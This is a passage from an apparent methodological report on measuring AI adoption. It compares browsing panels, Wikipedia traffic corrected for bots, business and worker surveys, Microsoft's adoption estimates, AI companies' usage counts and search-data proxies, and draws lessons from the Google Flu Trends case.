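| First quarter of 2025 | 1.31% | 0.98% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.65% | 1.72% |
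| Growth between the two quarters | 26% | 76% |
| January 2025 | 0.41% | 0.54% |
| March 2026 | 0.93% | 1.08% |
| Growth between the two months | 127% | 100% |

AI's American share reportedly climbed to 0.93 percent by March, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.65 percent for the quarter. MediaPost's *Search Is Alive* gives the same American figures, so the discrepancy isn't one outlet's misprint. The report for the third quarter of 2025 had the same problem, with about 1.3 percent for the quarter and 0.72 percent for September, according to PPC Land's *AI tools stabilize at 1.3% while traditional search hits yearly peak*. The quarterly and monthly figures may use different definitions of AI tools or desktop activity.

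The two series differ in growth as well as level. Europe's share grew about three times as fast as America's in the quarterly figures, but America's grew faster in the monthly figures. A forecaster should therefore use only one of them. In both series, chatbot websites take up less than 2 percent of desktop activity, and their share is growing.

As with AI use at work, many people can use AI even if it makes up a small share of their activity. In March 2026, 34.8 percent of American desktop users in the Datos panel used ChatGPT, as did 44.8 percent in the EU and UK. People also do many other things on a computer, and an hour of shopping can involve dozens of page loads, which explains part of the gap between AI's small share of desktop activity and OpenAI's count of weekly users.

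It is also unclear how to count chatbot activity. Shi and colleagues found that a single ChatGPT conversation can produce many page loads and background requests. They grouped all loads of the same conversation into one session unless more than an hour passed between them. Counting every load will show more AI activity than counting sessions, even for the same people.

A share, like a Google Trends score, can also fall while the underlying count rises, if the total grows faster. ChatGPT's share of desktop searches slipped in 2025 although the number of searches on it grew, according to PPC Land's *Google holds 73.7% of desktop searches*.

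### Who counts as an adopter

Three studies used Comscore's data to find people who had adopted AI, and each defined adoption differently.

| Study | Who counts as a user | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | A household that visits ChatGPT in a given month | 4.6% in October 2024, rising to a peak of about 7.9% by July 2025 |
| *The Household Impact of Generative AI* | A household that has ever visited ChatGPT | 9.3% in late 2023, 16.3% in late 2024 |
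| Padilla and colleagues | A person who visits a chatbot at least once a week for three weeks in a row | 2,041 people in 2022–23, from a panel of over a million |

In late 2024, the share of households that had ever visited ChatGPT was more than three times the share that visited in October. The samples differ, so the ratio is rough, but many households had evidently tried ChatGPT on a home computer without using it there every month. A forecast that AI adoption would pass 15 percent that year could have been right or wrong, depending on whether adoption meant ever visiting or visiting in a given month.

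The household study also found that the share of browsing time spent on ChatGPT almost tripled, from 0.14 percent in late 2023 to 0.40 percent a year later. Over the same period, the share of households that had ever used it grew by three quarters. Because that second measure can only rise, it is useful to track browsing time as well, which can fall if people lose interest.

Panels can disagree even when their definitions are similar. Datos reported that 25 percent of its American desktop users used ChatGPT in January 2025, while Comscore's household figure never went above about 8 percent in the surrounding months. One possible reason is that many computers in the Comscore panel are rarely used, since only about half of the households ran a Google search in a typical month. The Datos panel may also include more work computers or more technology enthusiasts. Until the gap is explained, changes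 within one panel over time are better evidence than the level in either.

### What panels add to search data

Unlike search data, a browsing panel records both searches and chatbot use for the same person, so when queries for a subject fall, it can show whether the people who stopped searching were the ones who started using chatbots. Padilla and colleagues compared 2,041 early adopters with people who adopted later, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. The early adopters searched as much as before for about 20 weeks. Their searches then began to drop and ended up 21.7 percent below the earlier average.

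Searches with question words such as "how" and "why" fell steeply, while searches for website names held steady. We would expect this pattern if chatbots were answering questions that people used to type into Google. A forecaster who looked for an effect on search in the first few months after people adopted AI would have found none.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in later data. Searches rose briefly when a household adopted ChatGPT, then fell to about 39 percent below their earlier average after 20 to 30 weeks. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) also found a brief rise in searches, and adopters in their panel later visited a wider range of websites. They add that people may use the time a chatbot saves them to browse elsewhere.

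People choose when to adopt, which weakens these comparisons. A student who finishes a thesis might start using ChatGPT for job applications and stop searching for academic sources in the same month, and the fall in searches would look like an effect of ChatGPT.

Shi and colleagues therefore also studied a change whose timing users did not choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI let people without an account use ChatGPT's web search. Compared with people who had used Gemini, existing ChatGPT users without an account began to use ChatGPT more, but their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo showed no detectable change overall. Among households that had searched relatively little before, searches fell by 36 percent. An earlier version of the paper, which used other comparison groups, had found an average fall of 9.4 percent, according to Search Engine Journal. Chatbots probably replace some searches,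 but estimates of how many depend heavily on the comparison group.

Less detailed panel statistics can hide this kind of change. Similarweb found that 95 percent of ChatGPT's users also used Google in both September 2025 and May 2026. One Google search a month counts as use, so someone who cut their monthly searches from 100 to 10 would still be in the 95 percent. Google's monthly reach in the Comscore panel also stayed near 49 percent while ChatGPT's grew.

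### Who is missing from the panels

All of these Comscore studies cover desktop and laptop computers, so they miss people who use AI only on their phones. Those people may differ from desktop users in age, income and what they ask. The household study also excluded computers labelled as belonging to an employer, so it provides little evidence about AI use at work.

People who accept tracking software in return for rewards are not typical either. The table compares some groups in the household study's sample with American households that use the internet.

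| Group | Share of sample | Share of internet households |
|---|---|---|
| Head of household aged 25–34 | 9.8% | 16.1% |
| Aged 45–54 | 38.6% | 17.7% |
| Aged 65 or over | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| Income of $25,000–40,000 | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| Income of $150,000–200,000 | 2.5% | 9.2% |

The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to households from underrepresented groups. If age were the only difference, each household in the 25–34 age group would count as about 1.65 households. Weighting works if the young households in the panel use AI much as other young households do. It can't recover what they do on their phones or correct for any tendency of privacy-conscious people to refuse tracking.

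A newer kind of panel avoids some of these gaps by asking people to connect their ChatGPT accounts. *We Analyzed 118,000 ChatGPT Prompts from 12,000+ Users to Answer* (Fishkin, 2026) used data from the company Verso on 118,163 prompts from 12,321 people between January and October 2026. Researchers can read what people asked, which neither search data nor browsing records show. Because the data come from the account, they should also include conversations on a phone.

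This panel is better suited to studying what people ask than how much they use ChatGPT. It has fewer than ten prompts per person over ten months. OpenAI's figures from October 2025 imply about three a day for each weekly user, so the data probably include only a small part of each person's use. Fishkin also excluded 131 heavy users, which makes sense for a study of typical topics but would lower any estimate of total use.

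### Visitors that are not people

Automated programs, or bots, also open web pages, and some of them imitate people. In an October 2025 post, *New User Trends on Wikipedia*, Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, described an unusual rise in page views that seemed to come from people. It began around May 2025, and much of the increase came from Brazil. The foundation improved its bot detection and reclassified traffic for March through August. It found that much of the extra traffic in May and June came from bots built to avoid detection.

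After the correction, human page views were about 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024. Such a correction can turn apparent growth into a decline. In a hypothetical case, human views drop from 100 million to 92 million while 12 million bot views are counted as human, so the recorded total rises to 104 million. Without the correction, an analyst would report 4 percent growth in readers, although human page views fell 8 percent.

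The foundation attributes the fall partly to AI, including search engines' AI summaries. The reclassification is stronger evidence that the fall happened than that AI contributed to it, because page-view counts don't show where readers went instead.

The correction may affect a study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, who used Wikipedia page views to check their finding that students were searching less for physics concepts. The last academic year they studied included May and June 2025. If they downloaded the page views before the correction, bot traffic may have hidden part of the decline.

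Bots make up a large part of Wikipedia's traffic even in normal times. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* counts more than 88 billion automated views in 2025. Human views averaged about 508 million a day over the past decade, or 185 billion a year, so roughly a third of all views would be automated. Wikimedia slides put the share at 35 percent. Small errors in separating bots from people can therefore noticeably distort the human count. If bots make up 35 percent of views and a tenth of those views are counted as human, the human count will be about 5 percent too high.

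When Pew ranked individual articles, it also left out pages with almost no mobile views or almost only mobile views, since either can be a sign of bots. It excluded the article on Cleopatra too, because Google's voice assistant used her as an example query, which inflated the article's views.

The problem continued after detection improved in 2025. *Sudden traffic increase on 1 November 2025*, a public bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator, describes another jump across Wikipedias in Latin-alphabet languages. Contributors complained that it made their statistics unreliable, and one wrote that the figures for January 2026 were even worse.

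## Surveys and companies' own usage counts

Researchers usually check whether search or traffic data track AI use by comparing them with surveys or with AI companies' own records. Both benchmarks are imperfect, because survey answers depend on who was asked and how the questions were worded, and each company has data on only part of the market and chooses which figures to publish.

### What American surveys ask

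The Census Bureau asks businesses about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask individuals every quarter in the Real-Time Population Survey. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta has asked executives similar questions, and the polling company Gallup surveys workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the first three surveys and cites Gallup's result. The table updates the figures from the Census Bureau and the Real-Time Population Survey, and uses Allen's figures for the other two.

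| Survey | Who answers | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses with employees | Used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0%, October 2026 |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Adults under 65 | Used generative AI | 62%, May 2026 |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Employed adults | Used generative AI for work in the past week | 39.2%, second quarter of 2026 |
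| Atlanta Fed | Executives | Share of the workforce at firms that use AI | 78%, November 2025 |
| Gallup | Workers | Use AI daily | 8%, mid-2025 |

The Census Bureau's 25 percent and the Atlanta Fed's 78 percent measure different things. The Census Bureau gives every firm equal weight, whether it is a bakery with three employees or a bank with 50,000. The Atlanta Fed weights firms by their number of employees, so its figure includes everyone who works at a firm that uses AI, even those who don't use it themselves.

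The next table shows how much the weighting matters. It combines Census rates by firm size, averaged over the six surveys up to early October 2026, with Allen's figures for how firms and jobs are spread across sizes. The rates come from a chart by the software developer Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of all jobs |
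|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | about 23% | 95% | 26.6% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% |

The same answers give an adoption rate of 23 percent when weighted by firms and 34 percent when weighted by jobs. Even the higher figure is far below 78 percent. Allen suggests that executives know more about AI use at their firms than some of the people who fill in the Census form, and that executives may feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency. Low response may also contribute to the gap. The Census Bureau sends each survey to about 200,000 businesses, and in late 2025 it got about 20,000 answers.

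Estimates of how many individuals use AI depend heavily on how often someone must use it to count as a user. In the November 2025 Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35.2 percent had used it for work in the previous week and 12 percent used it for work daily. Gallup's figure for daily use, 8 percent, comes from a few months earlier, so the difference doesn't show that the two surveys are inconsistent.

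### How the Census Bureau's wording changed the answer

Until autumn 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. The question was not meant to cover simple tasks like drafting emails, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, says a business that used AI only to automate customer service could reasonably have answered no.

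In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions". The share answering yes was about 10 percent in September and 17.3 percent in the first result with the new wording.

Most of that jump probably came from the change in wording. Allen reports that the rate had grown by 3.9 points in the year to September, so two more months at that pace would have added less than a point. The new question would then account for more than six of the 7.3 points. This estimate is rough because no survey measured the rate with the old question just before the change. A government shutdown stopped data collection from 1 October to 13 November, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*.

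An analyst can't correct the series by multiplying the old figures by 1.7, because the increase varied by industry. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 47 percent in professional services and 159 percent in manufacturing, perhaps because factories use AI more in their offices than on the production line. Using 1.7 for both would overstate past AI use in professional services and understate it in manufacturing.

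Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a Census economist opposed changing the survey question because it meant losing track of growth between 2023 and 2025. Survey designers can avoid this loss by asking a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one for a few rounds.

The narrow question had already misled some readers. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo charted the Census data, and AI use at companies with 250 or more employees seemed to be falling, from about 14 to 12 percent. Willison's update, which uses the broader question, shows the rate for companies of that size rising from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October. The earlier dip may have been noise or a real fall in the use of AI for production, but it did not mark the peak of corporate AI use.

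The bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, after President Trump's order to rename AI. The form now uses the term "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI and examples such as "SI-powered forecasting or pricing". The consultancy Kent Applied tracks the results on its page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Two weeks ending | Wording | Businesses using AI |
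|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Artificial Intelligence | 23.8% |
| 4 October | Artificial Intelligence | 24.6% |
| 18 October | Super Intelligence | 24.2% |
| 1 November | Super Intelligence | 25.0% |

Since late July the rate had risen by a little over half a point per survey. At that pace, the last two figures would have been about 25.2 and 25.7 percent, so the new name may have lowered them by up to a point. But this shortfall could be chance, because the rate also fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026, when the wording stayed the same.

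Confusion might show up more clearly in the share of businesses that answer "do not know". That share rose from 10–11 percent in late 2025 to 13.9 percent after the renaming, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). IBTimes UK notes that nobody has shown the new name caused the rise. If it did, and some of the confused businesses use AI, the survey now slightly understates adoption.

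Payment records don't depend on how a survey question is worded, but they have other problems. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, about twice the Census rate. The data come from Ramp, a payments company whose customers are probably not typical of American businesses. Ramp also has an interest in convincing people that its figures are better than the government's. Payment records omit firms whose staff use only free chatbots, and they include subscriptions that nobody uses.

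### Do people report their AI use accurately?

Surveys can understate or overstate AI use. Early workplace surveys found that some employees used AI without their managers' knowledge, and Allen suggests that people may once have been reluctant to admit using it. Now they may be tempted to exaggerate. People may also forget occasional use or not realize that a feature in their office software relies on AI.

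To measure these errors, researchers would need to ask people how much they use a chatbot and then check their account histories. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to upload their complete ChatGPT histories. But the participants reported only their age and gender, not an estimate of how often they used ChatGPT, so the study can't show how accurate such estimates are.

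National totals are a poor substitute for this test. The survey rate for Americans under 65 is about twice Microsoft's estimate. If Microsoft's estimate were right and the two measures meant the same thing, about half of the people who said they used AI would have been mistaken or lying. Much of the gap more likely comes from Microsoft's method.

### How Microsoft turns Windows data into a national rate

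Microsoft's AI Diffusion figures start from the sites that Windows users visit. Misra and colleagues describe how the company turns them into a share of each country's working-age population. Here is the calculation for an invented country:

1. Microsoft finds the share of its regular users who visited any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and its own Copilot. In this country the share is 40 percent.
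2. It adjusts for users who refuse to send data. If the share who agree is below the world average, Microsoft blends the country's result with the global one. Here people agree half as often as average, so each result gets half the weight. With a global result of 20 percent, the blend is 30 percent.
3. It estimates access to computers. Microsoft divides the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share, then by the working-age population, and gets 0.55 devices per person. It rescales this number so that the country with the fewest devices gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. If those two countries have 0.05 and 0.95 devices per person, the result here is 0.6. Multiplying by 30 percent gives 18 percent of the population using AI on a computer.
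4. It adds phones, using the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic from StatCounter. If the two are equal, another 18 percent use AI on a phone.
5. It subtracts people who do both. Microsoft assumes that using AI on a computer makes someone no more or less likely to use it on a phone, so the overlap is 18 percent of 18 percent, or about 3 percent.

With D for the desktop share and M for the mobile share, the last step is:

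AI user share = D + M − D × M = 0.18 + 0.18 − 0.03 ≈ 33%

The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the estimate would be 18 percent instead of 33. Misra and colleagues say the real overlap is probably larger than they assume, and they expect this to make their estimates slightly too high.

The phone adjustment could also be wrong in the other direction. It assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportion as their web browsing. Graphite's estimate that apps account for most chatbot sessions suggests that AI use may lean more towards phones.

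Blending makes growth harder to see in countries where many people refuse to share data, including parts of Europe. In the example, a 10-point rise among Windows users would add only five points to the blended figure if the global average stayed the same. The device adjustment raises the estimates for the poorest countries. It treats a country with 0.05 devices per person as if it had 0.1, which doubles the country's estimated AI use.

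Some of the national figures are regional averages. Microsoft lacked enough data for Nigeria and Ghana, so it gave both the same regional rate, 8.71 percent. Burundi's figure, 6.37 percent, is also regional. Microsoft divides it by Burundi's own low rate of internet access to estimate that 55 percent of the country's internet users use AI, a higher share than in Norway. Because it mixes regional and national data, this estimate is a poor measure of AI use in Burundi.

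Estimates also depend on the period measured. Misra and colleagues put China's rate at 15.4 percent in their country table, which uses data going back to late 2024, but at 20 percent in a three-month average after the release of DeepSeek. They warn that Microsoft's data for China are incomplete.

Microsoft excludes people over 64, partly because a 2024 Pew survey, now old, found that only 6 percent of Americans aged 65 or over had tried ChatGPT. Microsoft sells AI and cloud services, so it could benefit if governments took a low ranking as a reason to invest. Misra and colleagues recommend spending on internet access and digital skills, which would also give Microsoft more potential customers.

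Even so, few other sources cover as many countries as Microsoft's data, and official reports rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses Microsoft's rates to compare countries, but it uses survey answers to compare the spread of AI in the United States with that of the internet. It charts both as "adoption rates", although the American rates in the two charts come from different methods.

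### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Anthropic and OpenAI have exact records of what happens on their own services, but they publish only summaries. The Anthropic Economic Index reports how much each country uses Claude relative to its working-age population. OpenAI Signals ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person. Both companies also publish what share of use is for work, but OpenAI doesn't break work use down by activity outside the United States, according to the *Global Automation Atlas* (2026).

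| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Economic Index | Claude conversations per working-age person | All other chatbots |
| OpenAI Signals | A sample of consumer ChatGPT messages, published as country ranks | All other chatbots, and ChatGPT accounts run by employers |
| OpenAI's weekly active users | Accounts that used its products in a week | All other companies' products |

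Counts of conversations and messages measure activity, so a few heavy users can outweigh many light ones. In the histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, the median user had 60 conversations and the average was 162. A quarter of users had 15 or fewer. If a country's Claude conversations doubled, the number of users might have doubled, or existing users might have talked to it twice as often.

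OpenAI's ranks can't show growth, because no rank would change if ChatGPT use doubled in every country. They also don't show how far apart countries are, so a reader can't tell whether tenth place is slightly or far ahead of eleventh.

Virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a person's traffic through another country, can distort any measure that locates users by internet address. Someone in Iran who reaches ChatGPT through a VPN server in the Netherlands may count as a user in the Netherlands. The distortion could be large for a small country that hosts many VPN servers.

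Journalists quote the number of weekly active users more often than any other usage figure. That number is a count of accounts, so a person who uses one account at work and another at home counts twice. If there were 115 accounts for every 100 people, a billion accounts would belong to about 870 million people. Someone who asks one question a week also counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day.

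OpenAI has also changed what its user count covers. It had about 700 million weekly users of ChatGPT in mid-2025, and in September 2026 it reported more than a billion weekly users across all its AI products. Some of this increase of over 40 percent could come from people who use Codex or another OpenAI product but not ChatGPT. The change resembles the Census Bureau's change of wording, except that a reader who sees only the headline number can't tell that anything changed.

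Both companies gain from looking popular, since growth attracts customers and investors. Their counts may still be accurate, but the companies can choose which numbers to release and when. Outside researchers can't recalculate the counts from the original conversations. More figures may follow, because several AI companies promised at a 2026 summit in India to publish statistics on how people use their products.

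### Do the companies' country rankings agree?

*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares data from each of the three companies with what it calls national AI exposure, an estimate of how much working time AI could save given a country's mix of jobs. It does not compare the companies with one another. For each source, the table shows how much of the variation between countries can be accounted for by exposure, and how much by national income per person.

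| Source | Countries | Explained by exposure | Explained by income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude use | 114 | 77% | 84% |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT rank | 88 | 81% | 87% |
| Microsoft, adoption rate | 106 | 61% | 60% |

These results imply some agreement between the companies. If two series both follow income closely, they must also follow each other to some extent. For two sources A and B, whose correlations with income are r_A and r_B, the lowest possible correlation between them is:

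r_A × r_B − √((1 − r_A²) × (1 − r_B²))

The percentages in the table are squared correlations, so they can go straight into the formula. The correlation would have to be at least 0.71 between Claude use and ChatGPT rank, 0.50 between ChatGPT and Microsoft, and 0.45 between Claude and Microsoft. The true correlations are probably higher, but these minimums are approximate because the three samples contain different countries.

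This agreement may only mean that rich countries use more AI than poor ones. Once Murugan and colleagues accounted for income and the share of white-collar jobs, exposure explained almost nothing more in any of the three sources. Microsoft puts France at 41 percent and Germany at 27 percent, but the study doesn't show whether the French also use Claude or ChatGPT more than the Germans do.

*The Delegation Divide* (2026) found a similar pattern across 101 countries, with a correlation of 0.86 between Claude use and an index of how much of each country's work AI agents could take on. But Anthropic's models produced the index's ratings, so part of the correlation may reflect the company's view of what Claude is good at.

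The companies' data differ more on how large the gaps between countries are. Murugan and colleagues estimate that a rise of 0.10 in exposure, roughly the difference between India and the United States, goes with 12 times as much Claude use per person. In Microsoft's data, the same rise goes with about 20 more adopters per 100 working-age people. Claude may be especially popular in rich countries, and people there may use it more heavily. Microsoft's device adjustment also narrows the gap by raising the figures for countries with few computers.

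Site traffic can produce a very different ranking. Misra and colleagues report that the World Bank study by Liu and Wang put Brunei, Suriname and St. Kitts and Nevis near the top for ChatGPT visits per internet user, and they suspect that a few heavy users raised those countries' rankings. Microsoft doesn't publish separate rates for countries with fewer than two million people, so none of the three could have topped its list.

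### Choosing a measure of adoption or intensity

The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming is the best measure of adoption among Americans because it covers people who use any company's AI on any device. The Census survey is the best source for businesses, but only for comparing results that used the same wording of its question. Anyone forecasting business adoption should therefore quote the exact question and state what happens if the Census Bureau changes it again. Microsoft's rates can separate high adoption from low in countries without regular surveys, but a difference of a few points between two countries could easily come from the adjustments.

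Surveys of whether firms use AI are a poor guide to how much they use it. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

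Company logs measure how heavily people use AI better than surveys do, because few people could say how many messages they sent last month. The most useful figure would be messages or tokens per active user, since a total per head of population combines the number of users with how much each one uses AI. But a company's per-user figure covers only its own products, so it can fall when people move some of their work to a competitor.

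Token counts are most useful for forecasting computing demand. Allen points out that heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, could be enough to justify much of the spending on AI. Surveys and counts of weekly active users miss increases in use per person, since they count a programmer once even if their coding agents process 50 times as many tokens as last year.

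## Whether search data match or predict AI use

Search data match AI use if the two rise and fall together, and predict it if adding them to a forecast makes the forecast more accurate. Most published comparisons test only for a match, and some would find one between almost any two growing series. The best evidence on prediction comes from influenza, where search data failed badly on their own but helped when researchers combined them with official figures.

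### What three surveys can show

The correlation of 0.57 between the search index in *Coupled-NeuralHP* and Pew's question about hearing of AI rests on three surveys. A straight line can pass through any two points, so only one point is left to count against a relationship. Statisticians call this one degree of freedom. For three points from two unrelated, normally distributed series, the probability of a correlation at least as far from zero as r is:

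p = (2/π) × arccos |r|

A correlation at least as strong as 0.57 would turn up by chance 61 percent of the time. Even one of 0.9 would do so 29 percent of the time, and only a correlation above 0.997 would meet the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the index tracks what people have heard about AI.

The search terms behind the index include "reinforcement learning", "self-driving car" and "facial recognition", and "ChatGPT" is the only product among them. The researchers combined the 20 series with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that captures the most variation across them. That average captured 59 percent of the variation, and they used it as the index. They left out the second component, which captured another 13 percent and separated out the later surge in searches about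 generative AI and its regulation. The index may be a fair summary of ten years of interest in AI, but it probably misses much of what changed when people started using chatbots.

### Two series that both rise

The correlation of 0.991 in *The New Pro Se*, between searches for "AI" and estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users, covers at most 11 quarters. The formula for a rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

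Here n is the number of quarters and d is the difference between a quarter's ranks in the two series. If both series put 11 quarters in the same order except for one swapped pair of neighbours, Σd² is 2 and the formula gives 1 − 12/1,320, or 0.991, which matches the published figure.

Many unrelated things rose alongside AI use in those years. The table below gives invented figures for a chatbot's users and the length of a city's cycle lanes.

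| Quarter | Chatbot users (millions) | Change | Cycle lanes (km) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 50 | – |
| 2 | 14 | +4 | 53 | +3 |
| 3 | 16 | +2 | 58 | +5 |
| 4 | 22 | +6 | 62 | +4 |
| 5 | 24 | +2 | 64 | +2 |
| 6 | 30 | +6 | 67 | +3 |
| 7 | 32 | +2 | 71 | +4 |
| 8 | 38 | +6 | 75 | +4 |

The rank correlation between chatbot users and cycle lanes is exactly 1, and the ordinary correlation is 0.99. But the correlation between their quarterly changes is 0, so knowing that the city built a lot of cycle lanes in a quarter doesn't help us predict whether the chatbot gained a lot of users in that quarter.

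Correlating the changes is a harder test because a steady upward trend no longer raises the correlation, but even series that are related can easily fail it. Eleven quarters give only ten changes, so a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Errors also matter more, since a two-point error is small next to a level of 60 but large next to a change of 3. OpenAI announces ChatGPT's user numbers at irregular intervals, so quarterly figures may also depend partly on how a researcher fills the gaps.

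*The New Pro Se* uses the two series to support a different measure, the share of court complaints whose style resembles AI writing. That share has rank correlations of about 0.94 with both searches and users, which is weak support for the same reason. After ChatGPT's release, the share with AI-like features rose by a net 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely, but by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI drafting. This gap is better evidence of AI use than the correlations are, because a general change in how people write would probably have affected both kinds of complaint.

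### Comparisons across countries and states

Liu and colleagues compared Google Trends scores with Semrush's estimates of ChatGPT traffic in many countries, using about 2,000 monthly observations from 2023 and early 2024. They compared each country only with itself over time because scores from different countries aren't on the same scale. Their results are elasticities, the percentage change in traffic associated with a 1 percent change in searches. The last column converts these to the change associated with a doubling of searches.

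| Search term | Compared with | Elasticity | If searches double |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ChatGPT" | Visits | 0.64 | up 56% |
| "ChatGPT" | Users | 0.44 | up 36% |
| "AI" | Visits | 0.20 | up 15% |
| "AI" | Users | −0.01 | down 1% |

Searches for "ChatGPT" tracked ChatGPT's traffic much better than searches for "AI" did. Searches for "AI" had essentially no relationship with the number of ChatGPT users, although *The New Pro Se* found a nearly perfect rank correlation between similar quantities over a longer period. A forecaster with only search data should therefore use searches for "ChatGPT" rather than "AI" to track ChatGPT, at least over periods like this one.

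Even for "ChatGPT", a doubling of searches was associated with far less than a doubling of users, so assuming that the two grow in proportion would have overestimated growth in users. Noise in the search data could explain part of the gap, because random errors in a predictor push its estimated effect towards zero.

The analysis by Liu and colleagues has the same weakness as the correlation between two rising series. Searches for ChatGPT and visits to it both surged around the world in early 2023. That shared growth could produce a strong relationship in the regression even if countries with unusually fast growth in searches had no unusual growth in traffic. Adding a separate effect for each month would have removed the worldwide growth, but they adjusted only for differences between countries.

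They also compared two proxies, checking Semrush's traffic estimates against Google Trends and treating agreement as a sign that the estimates were good. A forecaster who wants to validate Google Trends can't then assume the estimates are correct. The two sources may even share errors, since most of the tools Semrush relies on work only with Google's search engine. Both are poor measures for China, where people mainly use other search engines.

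Search and traffic data can also agree, and correctly record a slowdown in the growth of AI use, without showing whether it will last. Growth in visits to ChatGPT and in searches for it slowed in mid-2023, which Liu and colleagues read as a sign that ChatGPT might have reached much of its potential market. In 2025, Liu and colleagues described growth in the use of AI tools as accelerating.

Some researchers have used searches to rank places by AI use without checking the ranking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Laws and AI Adoption* (2025) compared the number of AI laws in each American state with searches for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and found a moderate positive correlation. The policy group used searches because companies had not published user numbers by state, so it couldn't test whether states that search more for chatbots also use them more.

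Even if searches match AI use, a correlation between a state's AI laws and its searches for ChatGPT wouldn't show that the laws encourage adoption. A state with a large technology industry may have more people who look up chatbots and more legislators who write bills about them. Comparing searches in the same states before and after they passed laws would be a better test, though a new law could make people search for ChatGPT.

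Comparisons also fail where Google handles only part of a country's searches. Ben-Zion and colleagues warn that Google Trends doesn't reliably reflect search behaviour in places where many people use a domestic service such as Yandex. If Google users there are also more interested in American technology, Google Trends scores will overstate the population's interest in ChatGPT.

### Google Flu Trends

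Google launched Google Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figures a week or two after the visits.

Google's engineers tested 50 million common queries and chose the 45 that together best matched past CDC figures. They had only 1,152 figures to match, so some queries were bound to fit by coincidence. Searches about high school basketball followed the flu closely because the basketball season runs through the winter, and the engineers had to remove them by hand. Other queries that matched only because of the time of year would have been harder to spot.

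This weakness led the model to underestimate the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began in spring, outside the usual flu season. Google revised the model, but in later years its estimates were too high. In the journal *Science* in 2014, David Lazer and colleagues reported that Google's estimates had exceeded the CDC's figures in 100 of 108 weeks starting in August 2011. In the winter of 2012–13, Google's estimate reached about twice the official level.

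Google blamed the error that winter on heavy media coverage, since news about a severe flu season can make healthy people search for symptoms. Lazer and colleagues put more weight on changes to the search engine, which had begun to suggest health searches to its users. Outsiders couldn't measure how much each cause contributed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Lazer and colleagues also tested whether Google's estimates were better than a forecast made without search data. They estimated the current level of flu from older CDC figures and the usual seasonal pattern, then added Google's estimates to see if the forecast improved. The errors below are in percentage points of doctor visits.

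| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC data | 0.311 |
| Both combined | 0.232 |

Older official data were much more accurate than Google Flu Trends, which was meant to improve on them. But adding Google's estimates to the official data cut the remaining error by 25 percent, so the searches did contain useful information, and the mistake was to use them alone.

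Later flu models took this approach. Djorno and colleagues describe one called ARGO, which starts from past flu activity and adds Google searches. It uses a statistical method, LASSO, that gives no weight to searches that add little to the forecast. Each new official figure also shows how far off the last estimate was, which helps to correct such a model when search behaviour changes. Google Flu Trends had no such weekly correction, so its estimates could stay too high for months.

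### What cleaning adds

Djorno and colleagues' study of flu hospitalizations shows how much the preparation of search data matters. They began with about 500 flu-related searches per state, or 28,580 series in all. They kept 814 series with few zeros, grouped 8,841 sparser ones into 341 clusters, and discarded the rest, which were almost entirely zeros.

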